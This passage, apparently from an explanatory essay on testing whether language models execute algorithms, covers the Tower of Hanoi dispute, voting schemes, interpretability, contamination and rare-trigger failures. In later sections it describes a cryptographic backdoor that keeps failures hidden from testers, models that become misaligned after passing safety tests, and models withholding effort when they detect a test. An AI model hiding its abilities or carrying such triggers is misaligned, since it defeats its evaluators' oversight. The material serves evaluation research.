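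The aⁿ formula predicts part of this collapse. Each extra disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the probability of success. A model with 99.5% accuracy per move would solve the puzzle 86% of the time with five disks, 28% with eight and 0.6% with ten. Its success rate would drop sharply as disks are added, even though it is equally reliable on every move.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, raised three objections to the test itself.

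- **Length of the answer.** At about ten tokens per move, a list for 13 disks doesn't fit into 64,000 tokens. In another person's replication, a model broke off its list with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".
- **Impossible puzzles.** In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, there is no solution, but Shojaee and colleagues counted these cases as failures.
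- **Form of the answer.** When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they almost always succeeded. There were too few trials for a reliable figure.

The token limit doesn't explain the main result, because most models collapsed before nine disks, when the list needs only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen corrected an earlier version of the comment that had overestimated the length, and now argues that models choose to cut long answers short. This is plausible. Zheng and colleagues had already forbidden their models to write "..." or "Repeat" because the models skipped steps in long outputs. But one quotation isn't enough to establish how many of Apple's failures had this cause.

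Writing a program is also a different task from making the moves. The standard solution is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks, so a model can write it even if it can't carry out 32,767 moves. Lawsen's result shows that the models knew a procedure, but Apple tested whether they could execute it.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and Raju and Netrapalli both attribute the collapse to execution failures. The models started correctly and continued for many moves, so they already had a workable plan. That would also explain why giving them the algorithm didn't help, since they already knew it. Raju and Netrapalli repeated the experiment with ten disks labelled in random order and a simple rule for each move, and varied the number of moves the models had to list. As the list grew, accuracy fell in the same way, and their formula for accumulating errors fitted the results well.

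A constant error rate still doesn't easily explain some of Apple's observations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake around move 100 with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve. If every move carried the same risk of error, the number of disks wouldn't affect when the first mistake tends to occur. The same model often failed the River Crossing puzzle at about the fourth move, even with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Slips on easy steps don't explain a failure that early, and Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few examples of the puzzle in training.

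The Apple experiment didn't show independent errors, its output limit mattered only for the largest puzzles, and the models could check and repair their work before answering. Whether a collapse counts as inability depends on the claim under test. A model that fails nearly every puzzle with ten disks can't compute that function in the form the tester asked for, whatever the reason. But the failures alone don't show that the model lacks the procedure. To claim that, a tester needs to look at the individual moves.

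### A million steps without an error

Engineers have long built reliable machines from unreliable parts by repeating each operation and comparing the results. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Even with 99.9% accuracy per move, a model working alone would have about a 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ chance of finishing without an error.

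Their system, MAKER, calls a language model separately for every move. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without built-in reasoning.

1. The program sends the model a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. It sends nothing else from the history.
2. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position.
3. The program discards replies that are longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted.
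4. It keeps asking the same question until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
5. It adopts that answer and uses the new position for the next call.

The program corrects errors only through agreement between replies, and never compares a vote with the correct answer. It needed at least three replies for each move, or more than three million in all, and the final solution contained no mistakes.

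The odds that voting chooses the right answer grow exponentially with the required lead k. Suppose each reply is right with probability p and all wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case. Swapping right and wrong votes in any sequence that ends with the right answer k votes ahead gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead, and the new sequence is less likely by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ. Every sequence can be paired this way, so the odds of choosing the right answer are (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1.

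With p at 99.9%, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right. A lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer runs need few extra votes.

Voting works far less well on long sequences of moves. If each vote covered 10,000 moves, only about one reply in 22,000 would be entirely right, and the program would have to wait a very long time for correct replies to agree. Splitting the task into single moves is therefore essential.

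Voting also depends on errors not repeating. In a trial with 10,000 random moves, GPT-4.1-mini never repeated a mistake on the same move. In the full run, however, the first two replies were both wrong on more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Many of these repeated errors occurred in very long or badly formatted replies, so discarding such replies made repeated errors rarer. The run would have failed if the model had usually made the same mistake on even one move.

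*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports only small gains from majority voting with Gemma3-12B, but in a less favourable setting. The model was usually wrong when it had to add two numbers in one turn without reasoning first, so most of the votes were wrong too.

In the cup task, the tester could prevent repeated errors by disguising each question with new random rearrangements, as in the section on what a pass proves. But a program like MAKER would change what the test measures, because it would store the row of cups between calls and use the model only to compute the next update. A lookup table with 14,400 entries could then complete a million steps without a mistake.

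## Telling the procedure from another way of getting the same answers

As the cup task showed, a verifier can't tell from right answers alone which procedure a prover follows. Suppose one prover finds the greatest common divisor (GCD) of 212 and 159 with Euclid's algorithm, which divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. Here 212 = 1 × 159 + 53, and 159 = 3 × 53 + 0, so the GCD is 53. Another prover could factor the numbers into 2 × 2 × 53 and 3 × 53 and pick out the prime they share. The two methods agree on every pair of positive whole numbers, so a verifier that sent a billion pairs would get the same answers from both provers, unless one made a mistake.

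To learn about the procedure, the verifier needs more than answers to the standard problem. It can ask for the intermediate steps, interfere with them, change a rule, or send inputs so large that one of the methods becomes impractical.

### Asking for every intermediate state

The verifier can require the prover to write down each division in Euclid's algorithm, and can then check each line with one multiplication and one addition. Zheng and colleagues made models work this way on textbook algorithms. Their instructions asked for numbered lines, supplied the first line so that the model couldn't paraphrase the task instead, and sometimes split a comparison into a subtraction and a check of the sign. With these instructions, GPT-4 correctly judged whether the brackets were balanced in all 1,000 test strings. But only the last line was scored, so a run with a wrong intermediate state could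 still pass. The Turing machine experiment described earlier avoided this by checking every transition.

A model that gets every remainder right on random pairs can carry out Euclid's algorithm in writing, which a prover that can only factor cannot do. The test doesn't show how the model finds each remainder, because the list of remainders is itself a function of the input and can be computed in more than one way. The model may also use another method when it answers without writing out the steps.

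### Changing one rule

A tester could change Euclid's algorithm by subtracting 1 from every remainder that is odd and greater than 1. For 212 and 159, the first remainder is 53, which becomes 52. Dividing 159 by 52 leaves 3, which becomes 2, and 2 divides 52 exactly, so the changed procedure gives 2. A model that recognises a GCD problem and solves it in its usual way will answer 53.

In the cup task, the tester can reverse the notation on purpose, as the faulty checking program did by accident. The right answer to the three-step challenge then becomes 4 3 2 5 1. A model that answers 4 2 1 5 3 has probably applied the old rule, while a different wrong answer looks more like a slip.

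A prover that relies on stored answers, or on a shortcut that works only for the standard function, will fail such a test. But passing doesn't show which procedure the model uses under the standard rules. Someone who can follow the altered Euclid rule may still factor small numbers at a glance when the rules are standard.

### Reid and Vempala's five levels

*Does GPT Really Get It?* (Reid and Vempala, 2024) places questions about altered algorithms and inputs at the highest of five levels of understanding an algorithm.

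| Level | What the test-taker must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solve simple cases | Compute the GCD of 24 and 15 |
| 2 | Show every step | Compute the GCD of 462 and 948 with all the steps |
| 3 | Write the algorithm down | Write a program that finds the GCD of any two integers |
| 4 | Find an input with a given property, or explain the algorithm to a particular audience | Find the x below 55 for which the GCD of 55 and x takes the most steps |
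| 5 | Reason about a changed algorithm or input | If x is greater than y, does doubling x always increase the number of divisions? |

The answer to the level 4 example is 34, which takes eight divisions. The answer at level 5 is no, since 3 and 2 take two divisions but 6 and 2 take only one.

Reid and Vempala gave 34 students five questions each, one per level, on either Euclid's algorithm or the Ford-Fulkerson algorithm, which finds how much can flow through a network whose links have limited capacity. They analysed the 23 who said they understood the algorithm and answered at least half the questions. They also gave 60 randomised versions to each of three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

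The students' scores fell steadily from level 1 to level 5, and doctoral students did better than undergraduates on the top two levels, as expected if the scale measures depth of understanding. GPT-4 scored close to the doctoral students except at level 5, where the doctoral students did better. The models were better at writing code than at working through cases, while the opposite was true of the students. One question asked for a network on which Ford-Fulkerson finds exactly six flows before it stops. Six of nine students described six parallel paths, but none of the models' networks allowed more than five flows.

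These results are for models from 2024 or earlier and a small group of students, who may have been tired. Reid and Vempala note that a hard-coded script could pass the first three levels. The upper levels are harder to script, but both algorithms are in many textbooks, so a model may have been trained on discussions of similar questions. The scale is also deliberately defined to allow a test-taker's internal algorithm to differ from the one it is answering questions about.

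### Altering the state midway

Suppose a model has written the row 3 2 1 5 4 after two steps of the cup task, and the tester changes it to 3 2 1 4 5 before the model continues. The last rearrangement, 5 2 3 4 1, turns the altered row into 5 2 1 4 3. A model that gives this answer is using the written row, though the test doesn't show how it computes each update. If the model instead answers 4 2 1 5 3, the correct result for the original row, it either got the answer some other way or noticed the change and redid the step.

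Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can make similar changes there. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes Claude naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

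Addition has proved more difficult. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B from three successive stages of training. Schoolbook addition of 47 + 35 carries a 1 from the units to the tens, and removing that carry would change the answer from 82 to 72. Simple classifiers could detect such carries in the model's internal activity. Dalton then tried to switch a carry on or off in 64 test problems where this should have changed only one digit. One method produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of cases with the final version and 1.6% with the earliest. Another method, copying activity from a problem with the opposite carry, never produced the predicted answer.

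So a researcher may be able to read a quantity inside a model even if the model doesn't use it, or doesn't use it in the expected way. But these failures don't show that the model adds without carries. Dalton points out that the computation may be spread over many parts of the network, or that the edits may have been in the wrong place.

### Lengths at which a shortcut should fail

To rule out factoring, the tester can multiply a secret 300-digit prime by each of two others and ask for the GCD of the two products. Euclid's algorithm finds the shared prime in at most about 3,000 divisions, but nobody has published a practical way to factor such large products on an ordinary computer. A correct answer rules out factoring but not other fast methods, such as one that uses only halving and subtraction.

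A wrong answer is much weaker evidence, because a language model working by hand could easily make a mistake somewhere in 3,000 long divisions. The test is useful only at lengths where the shortcut fails but a model that follows the procedure would still usually succeed, and there may be no such lengths.

A model may also change its method as inputs grow, as Raju and Netrapalli suspected Gemini 2.5 Pro did when adding numbers. To hold it to a single method, they had it split each number into a list of digits and work through the lists, and they avoided the word "addition" because it might trigger a learned routine.

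### The dispute over modular addition

Small networks are easier to analyse, and researchers have paid particular attention to how they learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that small transformers learned to place numbers on a circle and add them by rotation. The networks first memorised their training examples, then developed the rotation method, and finally lost the memorised answers. A test on the training examples alone could miss this change of method.

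*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that similar networks sometimes use another method. The "Clock" method adds the two angles. The "Pizza" method takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and finds which slice it lies in. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although the first pair sums to 8 and the second to 10. The Pizza method therefore fails on opposite pairs, and networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers arranged differently.

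Zhong and colleagues exposed the weakness by removing most of these circles. A Pizza network got 91.4% of sums right with three circles left and 32.8% with one. A Clock network with three circles got every sum right. The full networks' confidence in the right answer also followed different patterns, so the researchers could tell them apart without relying on wrong answers.

Later work disputes that these are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found nearly the same midpoint geometry in both. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe all these networks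 as versions of one abstract algorithm, which picks out several overlapping groups of possible answers and chooses the answer that best fits all of them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar periodic representations in a model that generates images.

Researchers similarly disagree about networks that learn to combine rearrangements, the operation in the cup task. McCracken and colleagues recount that one team reported a general algebraic method, and another team then examined networks trained under identical conditions and found a different method.

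Some of the disagreement is about how much detail a description of an algorithm should include. McCracken and colleagues compare this disagreement to the case of two programs that search a network in the same order but store their lists differently. A tester who claims that a model follows a procedure should therefore state how detailed the claim is. Saying that the model "updates the row after each step" is a much weaker claim than listing the operations inside each update.

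### How language models add

Large language models seem to do arithmetic less tidily. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four models answering problems such as 226 − 68 without written working. In Llama 3 8B, a small share of the neurons did most of the computation, and each responded to a simple pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180. Each neuron slightly raised the scores of answers that fitted its pattern, and the right answer, 158, scored highest because it fitted many of the patterns. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

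The researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to a pattern of this kind. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fitted it by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. This is strong evidence that the patterns contribute to the answers. But the researchers chose the types of pattern, and these models process numbers up to about 1,000 as single units. The researchers acknowledge that a model that processes digits separately might work differently.

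Anthropic found a more orderly combination in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit. If the estimate is within a few units of the sum, 95 is the only candidate that ends in 5. This method differs from both a complete lookup table and the addition taught in school.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether the wording of a problem changes the method a model uses. In three Llama 3 models, they found a core set of neurons used for equations, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the activity of these neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. Failure in one format therefore does not necessarily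 mean that the model lacks the mechanism for solving the problem, though the copied activity may simply have carried over the finished answer.

A model may also use both heuristics and exact computation. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) acknowledges this possibility for its own results, since its methods can't single out one algorithm or rule out exact computation.

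### Why written reasoning may not describe the computation

When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it "in its head". That training does not force the model's explanation to match the method it uses.

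The steps a model writes before its answer can be misleading too. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. This is weak evidence by itself, because Anthropic's method captures only part of the computation, even on short prompts. When the prompt hinted at an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to it. This is better evidence, because the researchers could see the hint shaping the steps.

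Still, a model can use text it wrote before answering to produce its answer, but not an explanation it writes afterwards. Dalton tested whether such text helps by giving each version of Olmo the reasoning written by the others. Given the same text, all three versions were about equally accurate, and all did best with reasoning from the final version. The written steps evidently contained something useful to all three.

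Dalton also blocked the model's access to single lines of its reasoning. Lines that applied a carry affected what followed more in the two later versions than in the earliest one, while lines that only repeated the problem had little effect in any version. But only the final version was significantly more accurate when it reasoned first, so a model can depend on its written steps without benefiting much from them.

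Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose giving a model credit for explaining a procedure, which assumes that the model used the procedure it described. A tester could check this with something like the altered row.

### Comparing a model with an exact Bayesian reference

The tests described so far give the model a procedure to carry out. In Ozelim and Zenil's August 2026 study, the model has to infer the procedure from examples. It sees inputs and outputs of a hidden program and predicts the output for a new input. The researchers had listed every short program on their small machine, so they could calculate exactly how strongly the examples support each answer.

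1. Every program gets a starting weight, larger for shorter programs.
2. Each new example eliminates the programs that don't reproduce it.
3. The probability of an answer is the combined weight of the surviving programs that give it, divided by the weight of all the survivors.

Suppose the surviving programs that answer 01 have three times the weight of those that answer 11. The reference then gives 01 a probability of 75%. If 01 is right, a model that gives it 51% and one that gives it 99% are both scored as fully accurate, although the first is too cautious and the second too sure. Comparing their probabilities with the reference shows both errors.

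The researchers' score is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for the worst possible predictor, and 0.5 for a predictor that outputs 0, 1 or "end" at random. Models answered up to 92% of questions correctly, yet 45 of the 46 whose probabilities the researchers could read scored below 0.5. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time and scored 0.33. Accuracy and score had no clear relationship across models.

A model can score low without reasoning badly. The reference is optimal only for its own starting weights, and the prompt didn't disclose them, so a model could reasonably expect other programs. In one of the two task types, much of the gap also came from predicting where an output ends. The reference was unreliable there because the researchers had left out very short outputs. When they scored only the zeros and ones, 69 of 80 runs still did worse than random typing.

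Another of their results depends less on the choice of weights. The examples contain no errors, so each new one can only keep or increase support for the true answer, whatever the starting weights. The reference can still switch from a right answer to a wrong one if a wrong program with more weight still fits the examples. It did so once for every nine right answers it gained, and it always recovered by the last example. The models dropped a right answer about once for every two they gained. In 24% of the cases where a model had been right at some point, it was wrong after eight examples.

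Measuring accuracy only after the last example would hide these reversals. They suggest that many models weren't steadily narrowing down a set of possible programs. So do the wrong answers, 41% of which were exact copies of an output the model had just seen. But this evidence doesn't show how the models got the right answers.

### Whether the method should count

One view is that "can compute" should mean only reliable success on the function. Reid and Vempala define understanding by what a system can do, whatever happens inside it, and Yung's definition of computational power didn't depend on the method either. People say that a pocket calculator can multiply without asking whether it works in base 2 or base 10. If specialists can't agree on the algorithm in a network that only adds numbers up to 58, a definition that required knowing the procedure would leave the question open for almost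 every model and for most people.

The opposing view is that the method matters because knowing it lets a tester predict results on untested inputs. Nikankin and colleagues give this as their reason for looking inside the model. They say memorised answers may be enough for a limited set of problems, but a real algorithm extends to new ones. A tester who knows that a prover finds GCDs by factoring can predict that it will fail on products of 300-digit primes, even if it has never made a mistake on small numbers.

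Which view is right depends on the claim. For inputs drawn in the same way as the test, the sample already limits the error rate whichever method the model uses, so knowing the method adds little. In the cup task, the random self-reduction extends this limit to every sequence of the tested length. For longer inputs or changed rules, the sample sets no limit, and the method is one of the few grounds for a prediction. That prediction holds only if the model keeps using the method and doesn't make mistakes too often. A tester who cares about 1,000-step sequences can usually test the model on some, which takes less work and is more reliable than working out what happens inside the model at 20 steps.

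## When random challenges mislead about a language model

A random test puts an upper bound on a model's error rate only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test, and people may use the model on quite different inputs. The result can also mislead if the model's answers depend on one another, if the model was trained on similar challenges, or if something other than the model is answering.

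### Rare failures that are common in use

A model might do the 20-step cup task perfectly unless the same rearrangement occurs four times in a row. This happens in about 1 in 100,000 random challenges, so the model would answer 1,000 of them without a mistake 99% of the time. If the claim is about random sequences, the model should pass. But someone who shuffles the cups the same way at every step will get a wrong answer every time.

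In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) studies safety tests whose inputs differ from those the system receives in use. One example is a self-driving car that meets very little snow in testing but whose owner drives only in a snowy region. Another is a language model that rarely receives toxic prompts in testing, although some users write mostly in toxic language.

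Srivastava uses "trigger" to mean an input that causes the failure. If 1 in 1,000 inputs is a trigger, a tester who draws inputs at random needs 1,000 on average to find one, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. If triggers are as rare as four equal rearrangements in a row, the tester needs about 300,000 inputs for the same chance.

Suppose triggers make up 1 in 100,000 test inputs but half of all inputs in use. One model never fails, and another fails on every trigger. In 1,000 random questions, the tester will almost certainly see the same answers from both models, so must give both the same estimate. Their true failure rates in use are 0% and 50%, so the estimate is at least 25 percentage points off for one of them. Srivastava proves a more general and more cautious bound, which gives an average error of at least 12 points here.

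A tester who knows roughly how people will use the model can sometimes use the test result to bound the error rate in use. If no input is more than three times as likely in use as in the test, the error rate in use is at most three times the error rate in the test. This bound doesn't help with the repeated shuffle. If a user picks one of the 120 rearrangements at random and repeats it 20 times, each of these sequences is about 3 × 10³⁹ times as likely as in the test. For the cup task, the extractor described earlier can disguise such a sequence, but for many tasks there is no known way to do this.

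Srivastava suggests using a probe to try to detect the model's internal state behind the failure. The number of samples needed then depends on the quality of the probe, no matter how rare the triggers were in the test. But the theorem also assumes that the tester has a sample of inputs from actual use. With a probe that is right 90% of the time, the tester needs about 62,000 of these inputs to estimate the failure rate to within 5 points at 95% confidence. A tester who can mark the model's answers to them needs only 738, by Hoeffding's inequality. In a task like the cups, most of the benefit therefore comes from having inputs from actual use.

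### Why adaptive questions don't help in the worst case

An adaptive tester chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Srivastava describes a model against which adaptive testing is no better than choosing questions at random.

1. A secret random rule gives every possible input a number between 0 and 1.
2. The model fails if the input's number is below 1/100,000. Otherwise it answers exactly as a perfect model would.
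3. The numbers of any m inputs are independent, where m is the most questions the tester can ask.

After 500 right answers, the tester knows that those 500 inputs had numbers above the limit. Because the numbers are independent, the tester has learned nothing about any other input. Whichever question the tester picks next has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a trigger. By the union bound, the chance that 1,000 questions include a trigger is at most 1%.

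The model can compute each number from a polynomial with m random coefficients instead of storing a list of triggers, so 1,000 coefficients are enough to resist 1,000 questions. Pairwise independence wouldn't be enough, because several answers together could reveal a later one, as in the earlier example with ten coins.

This rule spreads the triggers evenly over all inputs, so on average they are as rare in use as in the test. Srivastava adds a secret key to make failures rare in tests but constant in use. Each input contains two long strings, and the model fails only if a hidden one-way function turns the second string into the first. Two random strings almost never match in this way. Someone with the key can find a matching second string for any first string, and so can make the model fail every time. The tester has neither the key nor a way to compute the hidden function, so they can't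 feasibly find a match. This part relies on standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography.

Srivastava acknowledges that typical trained models may have no hidden triggers, and leaves open whether adaptive questions work better than random ones on less extreme models.

### When adaptive questions find failures sooner

Adaptive questions help when the inputs that cause failures have something in common. Suppose a model gets 5% of cup challenges wrong when the same rearrangement comes twice in a row, half of them wrong when it comes three times in a row, and all of them wrong when it comes four times in a row. In 1,000 random challenges, it makes about eight mistakes. All the failed challenges contain a repeat, compared with 15% of random challenges. A tester who notices this can try longer repeats and will find within a few questions that the model always fails at four in a row. A tester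 who only drew challenges at random would need about 100,000 on average to get one with four in a row. In Srivastava's construction, inputs similar to a trigger are no more likely to fail than any others, so adaptive questions don't help a tester find the trigger.

Testers can also start from weaknesses that other models have shown. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered 100 school mathematics problems. Distracting material made the performance of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, collapse, while two stronger models handled most changes of format and wording. A tester who suspects this weakness can add distractions to the challenges.

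A program can do some of this searching. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trained a generator to add bugs to software, aiming for bugs that a model would fix in some attempts but not in others. The share of valid bugs that the model trivially solved fell from 61% before this training to 18% afterwards in familiar code, and from 72% to 20% in unfamiliar code. The method was meant to produce useful training tasks, but a tester could also use it to ask fewer questions that are too easy.

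The tester can't count failures from such a search towards the error rate, because the search was looking for failures. It's better to estimate the error rate from a random sample before searching, and to report the two results separately. Once the search has found a pattern, the tester can often calculate how common that pattern is in the test and in use.

### Answers that depend on one another

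The formulas for false passes need independent challenges. Repeating a prompt doesn't provide them, and rewording it may not either.

Fifty versions of a question with different names and numbers can pose almost the same problem, so a model's answers to them may not be independent. GSM-Symbolic, a test of school mathematics, has 5,000 questions made from 100 templates. If a model always gets either every version of a template right or every version wrong, its 5,000 answers give only as much information about its accuracy as 100 independent answers. In general, N answers in groups of b are equivalent to about N / (1 + (b − 1)r) independent answers, where r is the correlation between two answers in the same group. Even if r is only 0.1, the 5,000 answers are equivalent to about 850 independent ones.

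The GSM-Symbolic study found that 25 models scored lower on questions generated from templates than on the 100 public questions the templates were based on, and concluded that language models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, grouped the questions by template in their analysis, and found a statistically significant difference for only eight.

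Answers can depend on one another even more when they come from a single long conversation. Suppose a model reads the cup notation the wrong way round in 10% of conversations and keeps that reading for the rest of the conversation. If the tester sends 550 challenges in separate conversations, the model makes about 55 mistakes and almost certainly fails a test that allows 22. If the tester sends them all in one conversation, the model passes 90% of the time, even though the calculated chance of a false pass was below one in a million.

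### Models that have trained on similar challenges

Public test questions often end up in training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, only the first 60% of each problem in the public benchmark MATH-500. The model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. On a newer benchmark, it completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly. The researchers then wrote a generator for random arithmetic problems, and the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models fell steadily as the number of steps grew.

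Memorising test questions can reverse a ranking of models. *CoEval* (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters to memorise 200 public science questions. The model then ranked above GPT-4o-mini on those questions, but not on 100 new ones. *DVD* (2026) reports that training on reworded versions alone greatly raised scores on the original questions, and that the usual methods for detecting leaked questions were unreliable. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were much worse at guessing a hidden answer option in newly generated questions than in public ones.

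It's less clear how much familiarity raises the scores of recent models. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced familiar names in reasoning problems with fictitious ones. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) compared programming tasks based on online questions from before and after June 2024.

| Comparison | Model | Familiar or older items | Fictitious or newer items |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MemoReason* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% |
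| *DSEffi-Bench* | GPT-5.4 | 67.6% | 60.4% |
| *DSEffi-Bench* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| *DSEffi-Bench* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.3% | 63.5% |

Fictitious names raised Sonnet's error rate from 4.3% to 7.7%, a large relative increase despite the small drop in its score. The programming results are weaker evidence. Only 96 tasks were newer, so each score in that column could easily be off by five points. Models from 2026 probably also trained on text from after June 2024, in which case the newer tasks weren't new to them.

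*GSM-SEM* (2026) generates new versions of school mathematics problems on each run, changing the facts but keeping the calculation and the answer. All 14 models tested scored lower on the new versions. But a lower score on new questions can also mean that they are harder. Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic tend to be larger than in the public questions, although its creators had said that the range didn't increase significantly. After they corrected for this, four of the eight significant differences disappeared. That study tested only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to current models.

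Even when a model remembers a question, memory may not explain its right answer. In *From Small to Large* (2026), 12 models scored 7.4 points higher on medical multiple-choice questions that they could reconstruct from memory. But when a larger model beat a smaller one from the same company, its advantage came mainly from questions it was less familiar with. Altering the question gives clearer evidence of whether a model relies on memory. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) changed well-known riddles so that the usual answer was wrong. Models that could recite a riddle more accurately did better on the original and worse on the altered version.

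Drawing new items protects against stored answers, but the model may have trained on other items from the same generator, especially if the generator is public, like those by Stojanovski and colleagues. *Witness* (2026) trained a model on puzzle games with fixed levels, and the model also improved on new levels with the same rules. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls this kind of familiarity "distributional", meaning that the model has seen so many similar items that it can bypass the reasoning the new ones were meant to test.

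A model that has practised on a million cup challenges and then gets new ones right does have a low error rate on cup challenges. At 20 steps, it can't have stored the answers. But this doesn't show that it can follow unfamiliar rules equally well. To test that, the tester has to change the rules, for example by reversing the cup notation or drawing a new transition table.

### Tools and relayed answers

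The answers in a test may come from a system that contains more than the model. In a story by Block, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once. He lets the first one open, then opens with the same move against the second. He copies the second grandmaster's reply to the first board and continues this way until the games end. He plays brilliantly on both boards and is sure to finish with either one win and one loss or two draws.

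Block concludes that the games are no evidence of Jones's intelligence, because he only copies someone else's moves. The games are still good evidence that Jones and the two grandmasters together play excellent chess, though Jones would have no moves to copy if one grandmaster left.

The same applies to a language model with access to tools. The table shows what passing the 20-step cup test would establish about different systems.

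| System that answers | What it can do if it passes |
|---|---|
| Model alone, final order only | Find the order without writing out any steps |
| Model alone, with written steps | Carry out the task in writing |
| Model with a code interpreter | Write a suitable program and get the answer by running it |
| Model that forwards each challenge to another model | Get the answer from the other model |

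The right system to test can be the model alone or the model with tools. If customers will always use the model with an interpreter, the tester should include the interpreter. The result then applies to the combination, and a model that passes with tools may fail without them. When Długosz and colleagues asked models for Python code and ran it, larger numbers no longer made a significant difference to accuracy, but those scores measure the model and Python together.

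Block also compares his table of stored replies with a two-way radio. The person answering over the radio has to hear the questions, whereas the programmers who filled the table finished their work before the test. A tester can therefore stop anyone or anything else from relaying answers by cutting the connection during the test, ideally by running the model on a computer without network access. If the model is available only through a company's website, the tester usually can't tell whether another program helped, so the verdict should be about the service as a whole.

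The verdict also applies only to the version tested. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that testing a model's answers can't show how it will behave after further training. The study also produced language models that passed all standard tests of privacy, resistance to misuse and honesty, then became severely misaligned after a single harmless-looking update. An update could also change a model's score on the cup task, so each new version needs a new test.

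### Why a failed test doesn't prove inability

Block distinguishes a disposition, which is what a system will do, from a capacity, which is what it could do under the right internal conditions. A clever person who pretends to be stupid still has the capacity for sensible conversation. A test directly shows only what a model does under the test's conditions, so a capable model can fail for reasons unrelated to the task.

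A model that can compute the procedure may still fail a challenge, often because of the format. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much lower on MATH-500 when they received the questions in the official chat format, which they hadn't learned to use. Some of the apparent improvement from later training may have come from learning that format. When Długosz and colleagues changed the layout of the worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B often returned an empty answer. They suggest that it couldn't follow the unfamiliar layout and solve the problem at the same time. A model can also fail because its reply hits the output limit, as in the Tower of Hanoi dispute, or because it refuses to answer.

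A model may also withhold effort. Recent models often identify a situation as a likely test, so one with a reason to hide an ability might do so only when tested. A score below chance can expose a clumsy attempt. A model that gets 20 balanced yes-or-no questions all wrong can almost certainly work out the answers, because a guesser would do this only about once in a million tries. Failing every challenge is weaker evidence in the cup task, where a guesser has about a 1% chance of getting all 550 wrong. A model that hides its ability by answering at random can't be distinguished from a guesser by its score.

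Hiding an ability is much easier than faking one. Block notes that an intelligent being can feign stupidity, but it's hard to see how an unintelligent one could perfectly feign intelligence. His table of replies is meant as an exception, but it would be impractically large. In the cup test, a model that can find the right answers can still fail on purpose, but a model with no way to find them could pass only by luck.

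After a failure, the tester can change one condition at a time, such as the layout, the output limit or the number of worked examples. If the model then succeeds on new challenges, it already had the ability. Each change also gives the model another chance to pass by luck. The tester should therefore use these trials only to choose the conditions, then run one full test with a new seed.

### A worked audit

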